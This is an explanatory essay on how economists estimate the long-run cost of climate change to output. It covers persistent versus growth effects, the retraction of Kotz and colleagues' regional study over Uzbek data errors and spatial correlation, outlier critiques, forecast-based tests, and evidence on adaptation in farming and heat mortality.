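If warming permanently raises growth in cold countries, their gains eventually exceed everyone else's losses, and warming makes the world richer in total. This happens because a country can't lose more than all its income, but a country with faster growth can gain without limit. The result is hard to believe, which is a good reason to doubt the regional figures from projections that assume permanent growth effects, including the very large losses in hot countries.

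The 8.5% loss is close to the lower end of Nath and colleagues' range, although Harding and colleagues attribute recovery to catching up in general rather than to borrowed technology. The two results are not fully independent, because both teams use largely the same data on national output since 1960. Using another method, Centorrino and colleagues also find long-lasting but temporary slowdowns.

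### Separating lasting warming from passing weather

All these studies estimate the effects of climate at least partly from weather. In *Persistent Temperature, Capital Structure, and the Long-Run Level of Output*, Nguyen (2026) tries to measure the effect of lasting warming directly. Nguyen separates temperature in each of 192 countries into a slow-moving trend and short-lived weather, using a Kalman filter, which estimates a hidden trend from noisy observations. Nguyen does the same for output, then tests whether countries whose temperature trend rose faster between 1970 and 2022 ended up with lower output trends.

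Economies returned to their old growth rate, but with a lower level of output. A lasting rise of 1°C is associated with total output about 22% lower in the long run. Only about 2.3% of the remaining gap between output and that lower level closes each year, so half the loss arrives after about 30 years and 90% after nearly a century. Growth is about 0.6 percentage points a year lower in the first few years, and this drag then fades.

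If adjustment is that slow, studies that follow output for ten years miss most of the damage. At Nguyen's rate, only about a fifth of the final loss would occur in that time. Much of the harm from this century's warming would come in the next century, even if warming did not permanently lower the growth rate.

Nguyen's 22% loss per degree of lasting warming is in total output, while Bilal and Känzig's 22% is in output *per person*, so the match is not strong support for their estimate. Most of the loss Nguyen finds comes from population. A degree of lasting warming goes with a population about 19% smaller and income per person about 5% lower, and the 5% is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

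Nguyen cautions that the link with population may not be causal, because many cold, rich countries have warmed quickly and also have slow population growth, with ageing and falling birth rates that are unrelated to climate. When Nguyen compares only countries in the same climate zone, the effect of global warming on total output falls by about 40% but remains statistically significant.

In advanced economies, income per person is also lower, by about 24% per degree of warming, but this result is only marginally significant. Warming in these economies is associated with less capital per worker but little change in productivity. Countries with more capital, and longer-lasting capital, appear to lose more. Nguyen suggests that buildings and infrastructure designed for a cooler climate are poorly suited to a warmer one and take decades to replace. The effect would then be persistent but not permanent,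 because the mismatch ends once owners replace the old capital.

Nguyen's method is better at measuring how long losses build than at testing whether they stop, because it assumes a stable long-run relationship between the level of temperature and the level of output. That assumption rules out a permanent effect on growth. A separate test gives only moderate support for such a relationship, with results significant at the 10% level in the full sample and at the 5% level when countries that had exceptional growth spurts are excluded.

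### Why sixty years of data can't settle it

A researcher can directly observe what a degree of warming does after a century only by tracking output for that long, ideally after more than one episode of warming. Most countries have good national accounts only from around 1960. Bilal and Stock explain that data from more countries make the short-run estimates more precise but add nothing about the long run, because every country's record covers the same few decades. Economists who study interest rates can avoid this problem because they mostly want to know the effects over the next few years.

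Longer projections therefore need an assumption about the years that the data don't cover. Dell and colleagues assume that effects stop changing after a fixed number of years, and Kahn and colleagues choose a formula for how the effects fade, so both infer long-run effects from short-run behaviour. Nath and colleagues measure effects directly over ten years and rely on growth theory for later years.

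In the technology model, the long-run loss depends heavily on ω. If a lasting rise in temperature lowers μ by 1%, the loss after ten years is 7% with ω = 0.08 and 9% with ω = 0.02, a difference too small to detect in the weather data. After a century, the losses are 12% and 35%.

Bilal and Stock conclude that the evidence favours persistent effects over both growth effects and purely temporary ones, but they stress that this conclusion depends on theory and judgement as well as data. From studies of local temperature, they estimate an average loss of about 2 to 3% of output for each degree of lasting warming.

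The theoretical case is strongest against growth effects that differ between countries. Permanent divergence would mean that countries had stopped learning from one another, which is unlikely given 60 years of similar growth rates in very different climates. The case is weaker for a country that war or isolation cuts off from foreign technology, because a world average for ω may not describe it well. Every country in the model also depends on the frontier, so a slowdown there would reach all of them, and comparisons between countries would not reveal it.

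## Can historical data measure the loss?

Projections of long-run losses start from an estimate of heat's short-run effect on output, and economists disagree about how well they can measure even that. The best-known failed attempt is a study of regional economies that *Nature* published in April 2024 and retracted in December 2025.

### A 19% loss by 2049

Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (2024), in *The economic commitment of climate change*, tried to learn more from the historical record by using about 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions within countries. The data covered rainfall, daily variability and extremes as well as average temperature. They projected that average income in 2049 would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. At 2% annual growth, that would delay income growth by ten to eleven years. Under high emissions, they projected a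 loss of about 62% in 2100.

They called the mid-century loss "committed" because past emissions would cause it whatever governments did next. The 19% is a population-weighted average of regional losses, so poor and populous regions count for more than they would if the loss were measured as a share of world output.

The loss is large partly because of how long the effect lasts in the model. In simplified form, the regression is

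growth in year *t* = β₀Δ*T*ₜ + β₁Δ*T*ₜ₋₁ + β₂Δ*T*ₜ₋₂ + … + other terms

where Δ*T* is the change in temperature from one year to the next. The largest version goes back ten years. If a region warms by one degree and stays there, the total loss is roughly the sum of all the βs. If each year's effect is 1% for ten years, the region ends up about 10% poorer. If the effect starts at 1% and halves each year, it ends up about 2% poorer.

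According to Pielke, a persistent critic of this literature, the estimated effect was as large seven years after a change in temperature as in the first year. Another critic, Hopper, thinks the effects should have faded and that a model with fewer past years would have been more suitable, according to a summary by EDHEC Climate Institute. One of *Nature*'s reviewers expressed a similar doubt before publication, writing, "I have a hard time in believing the results". The reviewer approved the paper after an exchange with its authors.

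The Network for Greening the Financial System, a forum of central banks and financial supervisors, soon built the estimate into the scenarios it published in November 2024. Supervisors use these scenarios to test whether banks could withstand climate losses. The new scenarios projected larger losses than the network's earlier ones.

### The error in Uzbekistan's data

Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, who also co-wrote the Burke study, checked the result by removing one country at a time. Removing almost any country changed the projections only slightly, but removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 19% to 6% in 2050 and from 62% to 23% in 2100, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*.

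In the dataset, Uzbekistan's output fell by almost 90% in 2000, and some of its regions grew by more than 90% in 2010. The World Bank's figures for the country show annual growth between −0.2% and 7.7% over 40 years. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), where the study's authors work, explains the 2000 drop in *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025). The figures for 1995–1999 came from one source and had been converted with market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for price differences. The figures from 2000 came from another source, and the mismatch looked like an economic collapse.

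A country this small can matter because of how a regression calculates a slope. With one variable, the formula is

slope = sum of (temperature deviation × growth deviation) / sum of (temperature deviation)²

A region that is 0.3°C warmer than usual and grows 2 points more slowly than usual adds −0.6 to the numerator. If a data error puts the region's recorded growth 90 points below usual in the same weather, it adds −27, or 45 times as much.

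### Regions that move together

The second critique concerned the margin of error. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, points out that dividing each country into about 20 regions greatly increases the number of observations but not necessarily the amount of information. If a country's regions always boomed and slumped together, we would learn no more from 20 of them than from one.

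Schötz measured how far they do move together, using the part of each region's growth that the regression leaves unexplained. Between regions of the same country, the average correlation was 0.65, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical movement. For a simple average, 20 regions with that correlation are only as informative as about one and a half independent ones:

20 / (1 + 19 × 0.65) ≈ 1.5

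Kotz and colleagues calculated their margins of error as though regions were independent of one another. Because regions are not independent, the sample was effectively much smaller than it seemed, though the loss of information in the full regression also depends on the weather data.

When Schötz allowed for correlation within countries, average temperature, the most important variable in the study, no longer had a statistically significant effect in any year. Model selection tests tended to favour models with few or no climate variables. Kotz and colleagues had found that the high- and low-emissions projections became statistically distinguishable from 2049, but with the corrected margins of error, their ranges overlap until after 2100.

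### The revision and the retraction

Kotz and colleagues released a revised analysis in August 2025. They corrected the Uzbek data, dropped growth rates calculated across two data sources, added another control for trends unrelated to climate, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. The central estimate of the mid-century loss changed little, from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. The estimated yearly cost fell to $32 trillion, about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times, according to PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025).

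Neither set of critics accepted the revision. Hsiang objected that the team had changed the method as well as the data, and compared this to altering an experiment to get the desired answer. Kotz replied that the extra controls made the estimates more robust, and PIK says that removing Uzbekistan now leaves the estimated loss within the main range of uncertainty. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research, that the 500 km limit still ignores many strong correlations, because regions in the same economic zone move together even when they are far apart.

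Schötz's own figures support this point. The correlation is 0.66 between regions of the same country that are more than 1,000 km apart, but only 0.17 between regions of different countries that are less than 1,000 km apart. The authors reply that correlations weaken with distance in their data, and that they also report ranges that group regions by country instead of using a distance limit.

*Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. They agreed with the decision and said they would submit a new version for peer review. In August 2026, PIK's page on the study still described resubmission as a future step, and no journal appears to have published a new version.

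EDHEC Climate Institute defends the wider field by pointing to its own projections, which use different data and give losses of the same order of magnitude. This is some reassurance that the harm isn't an artefact of Uzbek accounts. But estimates of the same order of magnitude can still differ by a factor of several, as do the ends of the authors' revised range, which are equivalent to delays of about three and nineteen years.

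### A weak signal among large shocks

The Uzbek figures were wrong, but real economic events can distort a regression in the same way. Weather explains very little of the variation in growth, so a few extreme years can affect the estimate as much as thousands of ordinary ones.

*When Forecasts Meet Reality* (Emmerling, Waidelich and colleagues, 2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, re-estimated Burke and colleagues' equation with 6,351 observations. Temperature and rainfall together explained 0.3% of the variation in growth that remained after removing country effects, year effects and country trends. Kotz and colleagues' regional model has many more climate variables, each with values from ten past years. In Schötz's calculation, adding these variables raised the share of variation explained from 25.5% to 29.1%.

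With thousands of independent observations, a regression can detect a real effect that explains only 0.3% of the variation. The result depends on the observations actually being independent and on no small group of them having values large enough to outweigh the rest.

Large outliers are common in these data. In *Uncertain impacts on economic growth when stabilizing global temperatures*, Pretis, Schwarz and colleagues (2018) used a statistical procedure to identify country-years that a growth regression can't account for. The procedure flagged 81, when about seven would be expected by chance. They were concentrated in central Africa and eastern Asia and peaked in the early 1990s, around the time of the Soviet collapse. Barker argues in *Econ Journal Watch* that a few influential observations also produced the results of a temperature study by Kiley that began as a Federal Reserve working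 paper. Kiley added checks for outliers to the published version, but Barker considers them inadequate.

Weak signals also make it hard to choose between models. Many of the 800 regressions that Newell, Prest and Sexton (2021) compared predicted unseen data about equally well, including some that left out temperature. Forecasting accuracy therefore can't show whether the effect is large, small or zero.

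A poor model might still fit historical data. *Climate determinism reborn* (2025), like Kahn and colleagues, objects to tying growth to the level of temperature, and adds that such models can match history because other, unexplained factors offset the effect of temperature. A projection that extends the temperature effect without those factors could be badly wrong.

### Different countries, different decades

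Curtin and Burgess make the most general argument against measuring climate damage from national output. They argue that the effect of weather on an economy varies both between places and over time, so researchers can't estimate it from the data without making strong assumptions.

They illustrate variation between places with El Salvador and Iraq, which have about the same average temperature and similar incomes. When they estimate each country's response separately, warm years go with higher output in El Salvador and lower output in Iraq. El Salvador is tropical and depends heavily on services, while Iraq is a desert country that depends on oil, but a regression that pools all countries gives both the same response.

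The response of output to heat also changes as countries develop. According to Pielke's *The Paper That Breaks Climate Economics* (2026), India's output has grown about tenfold since the 1960s, and the country now has much more irrigation, air conditioning and service work. A hot year probably did not reduce output by the same percentage in 2015 as in 1965.

In principle, researchers could let the response to heat differ for every country and year. With Burke and colleagues' data, they would then have to estimate 6,584 responses from 6,584 observations, and could not separate the effect of heat from anything else that happened in the same country that year. Giving each country its own constant response reduces the unknowns to 166, with about 40 years of data for each, but assumes that a country's response does not change as it develops. Most studies go further and fit one relationship for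 the whole world.

Pooling would be less of a problem if the result were a fair average. In a regression with country effects, though, countries whose temperature varies more count for more. Take two countries with equally long records, and suppose temperature in the first varies twice as much from year to year as in the second. The first gets four times the weight, because the weight depends on the square of the variation. If a degree costs the first country 2% of output and gives the second a gain of 1%, the pooled estimate is

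(4 × −2 + 1 × 1) / 5 = −1.4%

This is wrong for both countries, and it isn't their simple average. Small countries with extreme climates can therefore strongly influence the regression's predictions for other countries.

Large historical events can make the loss even harder to measure. Rwanda's genocide took place in a hot year, and Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Curtin says that such events implicitly help predict how the United States will respond to warming. Curtin and Burgess call these cases growth miracles and growth disasters, in which output can change in one year by ten to thirty times a country's typical growth rate.

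### Re-running three well-known studies

Curtin and Burgess then replicated three studies with the original authors' code and data.

Six of the more than 6,000 observations in Burke and colleagues' data account for about a quarter of the estimated effect of temperature, which remains statistically significant without them. According to Pielke, the effect disappears in data from after 2000. That is hard to reconcile with Burke and colleagues' finding of nearly the same curve in 1960–1989 and 1990–2010, although a sample that begins in 2000 is short and might miss a real effect.

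Kahn and colleagues' estimate also shrinks, but doesn't vanish, when Curtin and Burgess remove nine observations, and it changes with the period studied. Pielke also points out the odd result that a low-emissions path produces economic gains in sub-Saharan Africa, because Kahn and colleagues measure losses against warming at its past pace. The results of the third study, by Bilal and Känzig, are sensitive to El Niño.

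Deleting the observations that most support a result will nearly always weaken it, even if the result is true. But the six that Curtin and Burgess identify include wars and political collapses that had other causes, so there is good reason to doubt them regardless of their effect on the estimate. Burke and colleagues' estimate was therefore probably too high, and correcting for these observations alone would lower it by perhaps a quarter. Deleting observations can't show whether one global curve is a sensible summary at all.

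### What the critics do and don't claim

Curtin and Burgess argue that the size of the damage is deeply uncertain, and they accept that carbon emissions impose a cost on others. Some readers took the paper as evidence that climate change hardly affects the economy, but Curtin writes in a summary, "we are *not* claiming that climate change is economically harmless".

Jabusch, an investor, wrote about the paper for the magazine *ProMarket* and had its authors check the description. Jabusch makes the same distinction between how large the damage is and how well anyone can measure it. Curtin and Burgess favour policies that pay off under almost any estimate of damage, and Jabusch gives energy efficiency and cuts in methane emissions as examples. The article discloses that Jabusch's investment firm is built on a similar conclusion.

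Pielke goes further than Curtin and Burgess by arguing that there is no overall relationship between climate and output. Nobody experiences a national average temperature, and national output combines the production of millions of businesses that respond to weather in different ways. Pielke likens the regressions to using teams' payrolls and batting averages to study whether higher pay improves a baseball player's batting.

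This claim seems too strong. If heat reduces a farm's harvest and a builder's working hours, it reduces total output, and that reduction is a real quantity even if it varies by country and decade. The baseball analogy does show that a regression on totals reveals little about causes, and so is a weak guide to conditions outside the data.

The argument about too many unknowns applies to any study of countries over time, because all such studies have to assume that some things stay the same. Economists accept these assumptions when they seem roughly right. They are harder to accept here, because researchers apply the estimates to incomes and temperatures well outside the historical range. Hsiang defends the field by saying that one car accident caused by a driver's error doesn't make cars dysfunctional. That is a fair answer to the Uzbek mistake, but it doesn't address the problem of pooling.

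### Testing damage estimates against forecasts

Emmerling and colleagues worked out what each damage estimate implied for the recent past, then compared that with what happened. The comparison requires a counterfactual baseline for past growth, which nobody can observe, so they used IMF forecasts.

Every autumn the IMF forecasts growth for more than 180 countries up to five years ahead. Its forecasters draw on detailed knowledge of each economy, but there's no sign that they used climate projections in the years studied. If heat lowers growth, the harm should therefore appear in the gap between the forecast and the outcome.

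Emmerling and colleagues first ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there shouldn't be one. They estimated Burke and colleagues' equation twice, once with actual growth and once with forecast growth. Actual growth gave almost the same curve as the original study. Forecasts made a year or more ahead showed almost no relationship with temperature. The same test of one of Kahn and colleagues' equations gave similar results.

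This is useful evidence against the common worry that hot countries were on slower growth paths for unrelated reasons and the regressions picked up this difference as an effect of heat. IMF forecasters would have known about those paths, so the false effect should have appeared in their forecasts too. The test is less useful for ruling out results driven by outliers. Few forecasters foresaw the Rwandan genocide, and an unforeseen disaster in a hot year lowers actual growth but not the earlier forecast, just as real damage from heat would.

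The main test lowered or raised the forecasts made each autumn from 2010 to 2014 by the damage that nine published estimates implied for the temperatures that followed. The unadjusted forecasts missed by an average of 6.25% of initial income over five years. The table shows how much some of the adjustments reduced that error.

| Adjustment to the forecasts | Reduction in error, in points | Share of the error removed |
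|---|---|---|
| Howard and Sterner, 2025 | 0.36 | 5.8% |
| van der Wijst and colleagues | 0.16 | 2.6% |
| DICE-2023 | 0.06 | 1.0% |
| Burke and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 0.04 | 0.6% |
| Bilal and Känzig | −0.25 (worse) | −4% |
| Random changes of 1% up or down | −0.10 (worse) | −1.7% |
| Removing the forecasters' average optimism | 0.56 | 9% |

The best estimate removed about 6% of the error. We should expect small gains, since the world warmed by only about 0.2°C over the period. But correcting the IMF's usual optimism worked better than any damage estimate. Most of the gains came from lowering growth forecasts everywhere, and several estimates made it harder to predict which countries would fall short of their forecasts. Emmerling and colleagues point out that the IMF was already too optimistic in the 1970s, before most of the warming, so they can't rule out that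 the match is a coincidence.

Bilal and Känzig's estimates, among the harshest, implied large losses between 2014 and 2019 in Canada, Japan, Egypt, Eritrea and Madagascar, but growth in all five countries is hard to reconcile with such damage. Emmerling and colleagues conclude that the estimates may overstate harm in the short term, though they could still be right over decades.

The test may be unfair to large estimates because the IMF bases its forecasts partly on past growth. If warming had been slowing growth for decades, the forecasts would already include much of that drag, and subtracting the full damage would count that part twice. The test is better at detecting harm from a sudden burst of heat than harm that has been building steadily.

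Emmerling and colleagues also combined five of the better-performing estimates into a figure for Europe, weighting each by how much it had reduced the forecast error. They find that by 2023, warming since 2010 had lowered European output by about 1.0%, with losses ranging from 0.2% in Finland to 1.8% in Cyprus. The European loss is equivalent to a delay in growth of about six months. The figure depends heavily on Howard and Sterner's estimate, which has 55% of the weight, largely because it predicted losses everywhere when the IMF's forecasts were too high.

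## How much people, farms and firms adapt where they are

To project the cost of a hotter climate to 2100, economists need to know the effect of summers that are all unusually hot by past standards, after people have come to expect them. Even perfect records of every hot year since 1960 would show only the effect of one unusually hot summer when everyone expects the next to be normal.

The response to one hot year overstates the harm from lasting warming if people protect themselves better once heat becomes normal. They can install air conditioning, switch to crops that tolerate heat, or rebuild a frequently flooded town on higher ground, but none of these is worth the expense for a single bad year.

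An estimate based on year-to-year changes in weather understates the harm from lasting warming if people get through a hot year by using something that runs out. A farmer can pump more groundwater for one summer, and a poor household can sell its livestock. After several hot summers, the well may be dry and the animals gone. A factory can make up lost hours with overtime in cooler weeks, but a hotter climate has fewer of those.

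### Small changes and large ones

Theory gives a partial answer, which a hypothetical field can illustrate. The field yields 100 units at its usual 20°C, with a crop variety suited to that temperature. Each degree of warming reduces the yield by 3 units, whatever the farmer plants. If the variety is suited to a temperature other than the actual one, the yield falls by a further 2 units times the square of the difference in degrees.

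| Warming | Loss with the old variety | Loss after switching | Share of the loss that switching removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.32 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 1°C | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| 3°C | 27 | 9 | 67% |

Switching makes little difference when the change is small but a large difference when it is big. By the envelope theorem, being slightly off the best choice causes almost no loss. Regressions on small weather shocks can therefore come close to the long-run loss even if no farmer in the data has switched. Multiplying the loss from 0.1°C shocks by ten gives 3.2 units per degree, compared with a long-run loss of 3.

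A weather regression necessarily overstates the harm from a lasting change in climate only if people had already made the best choice for the old climate, can change that choice cheaply, and are not running down a store of water or savings.

Another reason the curve that peaks at 13°C includes some adaptation is that its slope at 25°C comes from countries that have had centuries to adjust to the heat. Kopits and colleagues accept that GDP studies may capture some long-run adaptation in this way, but not necessarily all of it or its cost. A projection from the curve also assumes that a warming country immediately takes on the habits and equipment of a hotter one.

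### Comparing decades instead of years

One way to detect adaptation is to estimate the effect of heat twice. A panel regression gives the loss from a hot year. A "long difference" compares each place's average output in one period with its average decades later, and asks whether places that warmed more did worse. If people have adapted, the second loss should be smaller:

share offset by adaptation = 1 − (long-run loss per degree / short-run loss per degree)

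If a degree costs 5% of yield in a single year but only 3% between decades, adaptation has offset 40% of the harm.

In *Adaptation to Climate Change*, Burke and Emerick (2016) applied this test to US agriculture by comparing places that had warmed by very different amounts. They found that adaptation had offset less than half of the short-run harm from extreme heat, and more likely none of it. The result is discouraging because US farming is among the richest and most research-intensive in the world. Dell and colleagues compared warming across 15-year periods and found a larger effect in poor countries than that of a single hot year, which is much weaker evidence for the same conclusion.

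Long-difference estimates use only one observation per place, so anything else that changed in the places that warmed most can distort them. Farmers may also take 20 years to conclude that the climate has changed, in which case the estimates reflect slow learning as much as the limits on how far farming can adapt.

### Are societies becoming less sensitive to heat?

*Are We Adapting to Climate Change?* (Burke, Zahid and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest attempt to track adaptation over time. It uses at least 20 years of data on each of 21 outcomes, including crop yields, deaths, conflict, crime and economic output, to estimate how much harm a fixed change in climate did in each decade. Any adaptation that worked should show up as less harm from the same change, so the method doesn't require data on what people did to protect themselves.

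Sensitivity fell significantly for six of the 21 outcomes, rose for five and showed no significant change for ten. The six were US maize and EU wheat yields, EU deaths, US income, US violent crime and US deaths from injury. Some of these improvements have slowed. US maize yields were much more sensitive at the start of the period, but their sensitivity has fallen little recently, and the improvement in crime has levelled off. The outcomes that became more sensitive include African civil conflict, US suicides, and maize and soybean yields in Brazil, where the harm from warming was about twice as large in the 2010s as in the 1970s.

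The count makes a general, rapid decline in sensitivity unlikely. It doesn't show that half of human activity has failed to adapt, because the margins of error for the ten in the middle are wide enough to allow meaningful change in either direction.

With updated data, Burke, Zahid and colleagues found that the curve relating temperature to growth in national output had not changed over time. Weighted by GDP, the effect of an extra degree was slightly positive at the start of the period and became steadily more negative. Since the curve did not change, the effect must have changed because of where production now takes place and how hot those places have become. This is hard to reconcile with Pielke's report that the effect vanishes in data from after 2000, and the disagreement is one more reason not to rely heavily on the curve.

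Evidence from the United States is more hopeful, since temperature now affects incomes there 20 to 30% less than it did in earlier periods. Both hot and cold days have become less harmful, so the gain does not come only from coping better with heat.

Progress in reducing deaths from heat can stall. The effect of a very hot day on US deaths fell until the 2000s, then rose again, and in the latest decade it was only slightly below its level in the 1970s and 1980s. In France, deaths from heat fell substantially after the deadly heatwave of 2003, but the French had been much more vulnerable than other Europeans, and the improvement only brought them to the same level.

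### Richer, but no less sensitive

Critics think this way of measuring adaptation misses obvious progress. The Breakthrough Institute's *No, Our Adaptation to Global Warming Is Not Largely Fictional* argues for counting deaths and damage per person exposed. By that measure, death rates and economic damage rates from climate-related hazards have clearly fallen worldwide. The newsletter essay *Economic development is key to addressing climate change* uses Brazil as its main example. Cereal yields there more than tripled over 50 years, even as they may have become more sensitive to heat.

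Both sides can be right. Suppose a field once yielded 1 tonne and lost 5% in a hot year, and now yields 3 tonnes and loses 10%. The farmer is far better off, harvesting 2.7 tonnes in a hot year instead of 0.95, but the share lost to heat has doubled. The tonnes harvested show whether people are better protected from hunger, while the gap between income and its counterfactual baseline depends on the percentage lost, because the baseline already includes the growth in yields.

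The falling death and damage rates are stronger evidence of adaptation than the yields, since they are measured relative to what is at risk. Yet Burke, Zahid and colleagues found that tropical cyclones of a given strength harm GDP as much as they used to, and that heavy rain increased US flood damage slightly more in 2008–2017 than in 1988–1997. They measured the extra harm from extra wind or rain, which can stay the same while the average toll falls.

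Higher productivity can make people more exposed to the weather. US farmers sow maize more densely than they used to, which raises the average harvest but widens the gap between good and bad years. Crop insurance has a similar effect because it covers losses in bad years. These choices make sense for farmers, who want to earn income rather than minimize their sensitivity to heat. Removing all of that sensitivity would cost more than it saved.

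### Learning from hotter places

Another method compares places that are used to heat with places that are not. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, did this for six staple crops that supply two-thirds of the world's crop calories, using yields from 12,658 regions. They let the damage from heat depend on a region's usual climate, income and irrigation. They assume that farmers in similar conditions manage their land in similar ways, so a region that warms and grows richer gradually comes to respond to heat as warmer, richer regions already do.

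Their estimates of the combined effect of adaptation and income growth depend heavily on emissions. Under very high emissions, the two remove 23% of global crop losses in 2050 and 34% by the end of the century. Under moderate emissions, which are closer to where current policies lead, they remove 6% and 12%. *Staple crops yields face 'substantial losses' in warming world* (Viglione, 2025) reports that in the moderate case, yields fall by 12.7% by 2098 without adaptation and by 11.2% with it. In the made-up field, too, adaptation removes a larger share of the loss when the loss is larger.

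| Region, moderate emissions, 2098 | Loss without adaptation | Loss with adaptation and income growth |
|---|---|---|
| World | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Africa | 16.0% | 11.6% |
| North America | 21.0% | 20.8% |

The rich grain belts gain least from adapting. Their farmers grow the varieties with the highest yields in a mild climate and have had little reason to prepare for heat. They could switch to hardier varieties, but would harvest less in ordinary years. Under very high emissions, US maize yields fall by 45% even after adaptation, compared with losses of around 18% in many hotter, poorer farming regions. The very poorest regions lose 28%, largely because they depend on cassava. Adaptation removes 79% of the harm to rice by 2100 but has no detectable effect on wheat.

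Losses of this size are serious for food supplies, which fall by about 120 kilocalories per person per day for each degree of global warming. The losses are less serious for total output, because farming makes up only about 4% of the world economy. An 11% fall in yields would directly reduce output by under half a per cent at today's prices, though food prices would rise.

As a rough illustration, suppose adaptation could remove the same 12 to 34% of losses across the whole economy. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel's 23% loss in 2100 would shrink to 15–20%, and the delay in growth would fall from 13 years to 8–11. A 5% loss would shrink to 3.3–4.4%, shortening the delay by less than a year. The share for the whole economy could be higher, since offices are easier to cool than fields. But the 23% already includes some adaptation, so applying the full reduction to it would count that adaptation twice.

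Comparisons between places can't show how long adaptation takes. Hot regions may have become resilient through generations of trial and error, which Burke, Zahid and colleagues suggest is one reason such comparisons find more adaptation than the past 50 years of data do. Breakthrough Journal's *Will Climate Change Really Take Away Our Breakfast?* raises two objections to projected crop losses. The ranges of uncertainty are so wide that a gain is quite possible for every crop except wheat, and the projections leave out technology that farmers don't yet have. The first objection is fair for individual crops but less so for the total global loss, which is statistically well established. The second is more important because seed companies can also respond to the climate.

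### Breeding crops for heat

In theory, new technology could either reduce the harm from warming or add to it. Moscona and Sastry (2022), in *Does Directed Innovation Mitigate Climate Damage?*, show that this depends on whether inventions make up for bad weather or rely on good weather. A drought-resistant seed is worth more as the climate gets worse, so warming encourages research into it. But a seed that yields more only in near-perfect conditions is worth more where the weather is still good. If most inventions are of the second kind, companies shift their research to the crops that warming has spared, where it is more profitable, and the damaged crops fall further behind.

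They tested this on US agriculture since the 1950s. They calculated how much more extreme heat each crop now faces, using daily temperatures in each county and the highest temperature each crop tolerates. They then counted new varieties and found that companies and public breeders had shifted towards the crops with the largest increases in heat. As a result, the average crop gained about 20% more new varieties. Private companies shifted more than public breeders did. Patents that mentioned heat, drought or climate change also increased, while other patents for the same crops did not.

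To test whether the new seeds helped, Moscona and Sastry estimated each county's "innovation exposure" from the crops it grows and measured how much extreme heat lowered the value of its farmland. Counties at the 75th percentile of exposure lost about a third of the typical amount, and those at the 25th lost one and a half times the typical amount. From this difference, Moscona and Sastry calculate that innovation has offset about 20% of the potential loss in US farmland value since 1960, and would offset 13% of the loss by 2100 under moderate emissions.

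Fitzgerald (2024), in *The Problems with Poor Proxies*, reanalyses the study's data and rejects its second half. The study measures "innovation exposure" by the average extreme heat in all the other counties that grow the same crops, rather than by counting inventions, on the reasoning that more heat there will have prompted more research. But heat in those counties tracks local heat so closely that multiplying the two, as the regression does, is nearly the same as squaring local heat. The result could then mean only that extra heat does little further damage on land where crops are already failing.

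When Fitzgerald replaced the measure with actual counts of new varieties and patents, the protective effect shrank by at least 99.8% and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Those counts treat a trivial new seed and a breakthrough alike, and a noisy measure pulls any estimate towards zero, so heat-resistant seeds may still offer some protection. But the 20% figure has little support, and the evidence that companies changed the direction of their research is much stronger.

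After the Dust Bowl, the soil erosion that ruined much of the US Great Plains in the 1930s, breeders turned persistently towards the worst-hit crops. According to Moscona's *Environmental Catastrophe and the Direction of Invention*, this softened the fall in farmland values and revenue. The Dust Bowl was sudden and highly visible, so it may have prompted a stronger response than slow warming does.

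Poor countries can't count on American research to adapt their crops to heat. Moscona and Sastry found that extreme heat outside the United States has essentially no influence on what American breeders develop. Even in the United States, they conclude, innovation falls far short of offsetting climate risk.

### Deaths and the price of protection

Studies can overstate the net benefit of adaptation if they count the lives or crops it saves but not what it costs. Tamma Carleton, Amir Jina and colleagues accounted for both in their 2022 paper, *Valuing the global mortality consequences of climate change*. Using death records from 40 countries, they found that very cold and very hot days both kill people, and that the effect is weaker where people are richer or more used to the temperature.

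Under a high-emissions scenario, warming would cause about 221 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100 if people's vulnerability did not change. Higher incomes and adaptation would cut that to 73. The cost of adapting is equivalent in value to another 12 deaths, which brings the total to 85. This total is worth about 3.2% of world GDP, though most of it would not show up in measured GDP.

Researchers have inferred the cost of adapting to heat from what people choose not to do, because there is no complete price data for things like fans, shaded streets and afternoons off work. Seattle and Houston have similar incomes, but a very hot day kills more people in Seattle. Seattle's residents could buy as much cooling as Houston's, so if they don't, the extra protection must cost more than it is worth in a city that is seldom hot. As Seattle warms, the benefit of protection rises and people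 buy more. When they decide to buy more, the cost of the extra amount must roughly equal its benefit. Adding up those benefits for each extra amount gives the total cost.

The method assumes that people know the danger and can pay to avoid it, which is often untrue. Burke, Zahid and colleagues cite evidence that better forecasts of heat and cold reduce deaths, which suggests that ignorance is part of the problem. Poor households in the United States often cut back on air conditioning on hot days because of the electricity bill. Bilal and Stock add that some protection, such as a sea wall, requires people to act together. Where these obstacles matter, Seattle's lack of cooling is weaker evidence of what cooling costs, and governments have room to make cheap improvements.

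### Does growing richer protect people?

There is good evidence that adaptation reduces deaths from extreme temperatures. Much of the fall from 221 to 73 deaths per 100,000 in Carleton and colleagues' projection comes from higher income, and much of the benefit is accidental. Americans bought air conditioners for comfort, but these also prevented deaths from heat. The expansion of community health centres reduced deaths from extreme temperatures too, though nobody opened them for that purpose.

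The evidence that wealth protects output from heat is weaker. Tol found smaller percentage losses in richer countries, but Burke, Hsiang and Miguel found that rich and poor countries respond alike at the same temperature, and the curve relating heat to growth has stayed the same over 50 years in which the world became much richer. In farming, some of the largest losses fall on rich regions. This suggests that wealth does much more to prevent deaths from heat than to prevent losses of output.

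The protection that comes with higher incomes also arrives later if warming holds incomes down. In Nath and colleagues' high-emissions projection, warming would set Sub-Saharan Africa's incomes back 7 to 12 years by 2099, and would delay any such protection by as long.

### What adaptation takes from growth

The remaining objection is that money spent on protection can't go into factories, schools or research. GDP partly hides this, because buying a new air conditioner adds to GDP just as buying a new lathe does.

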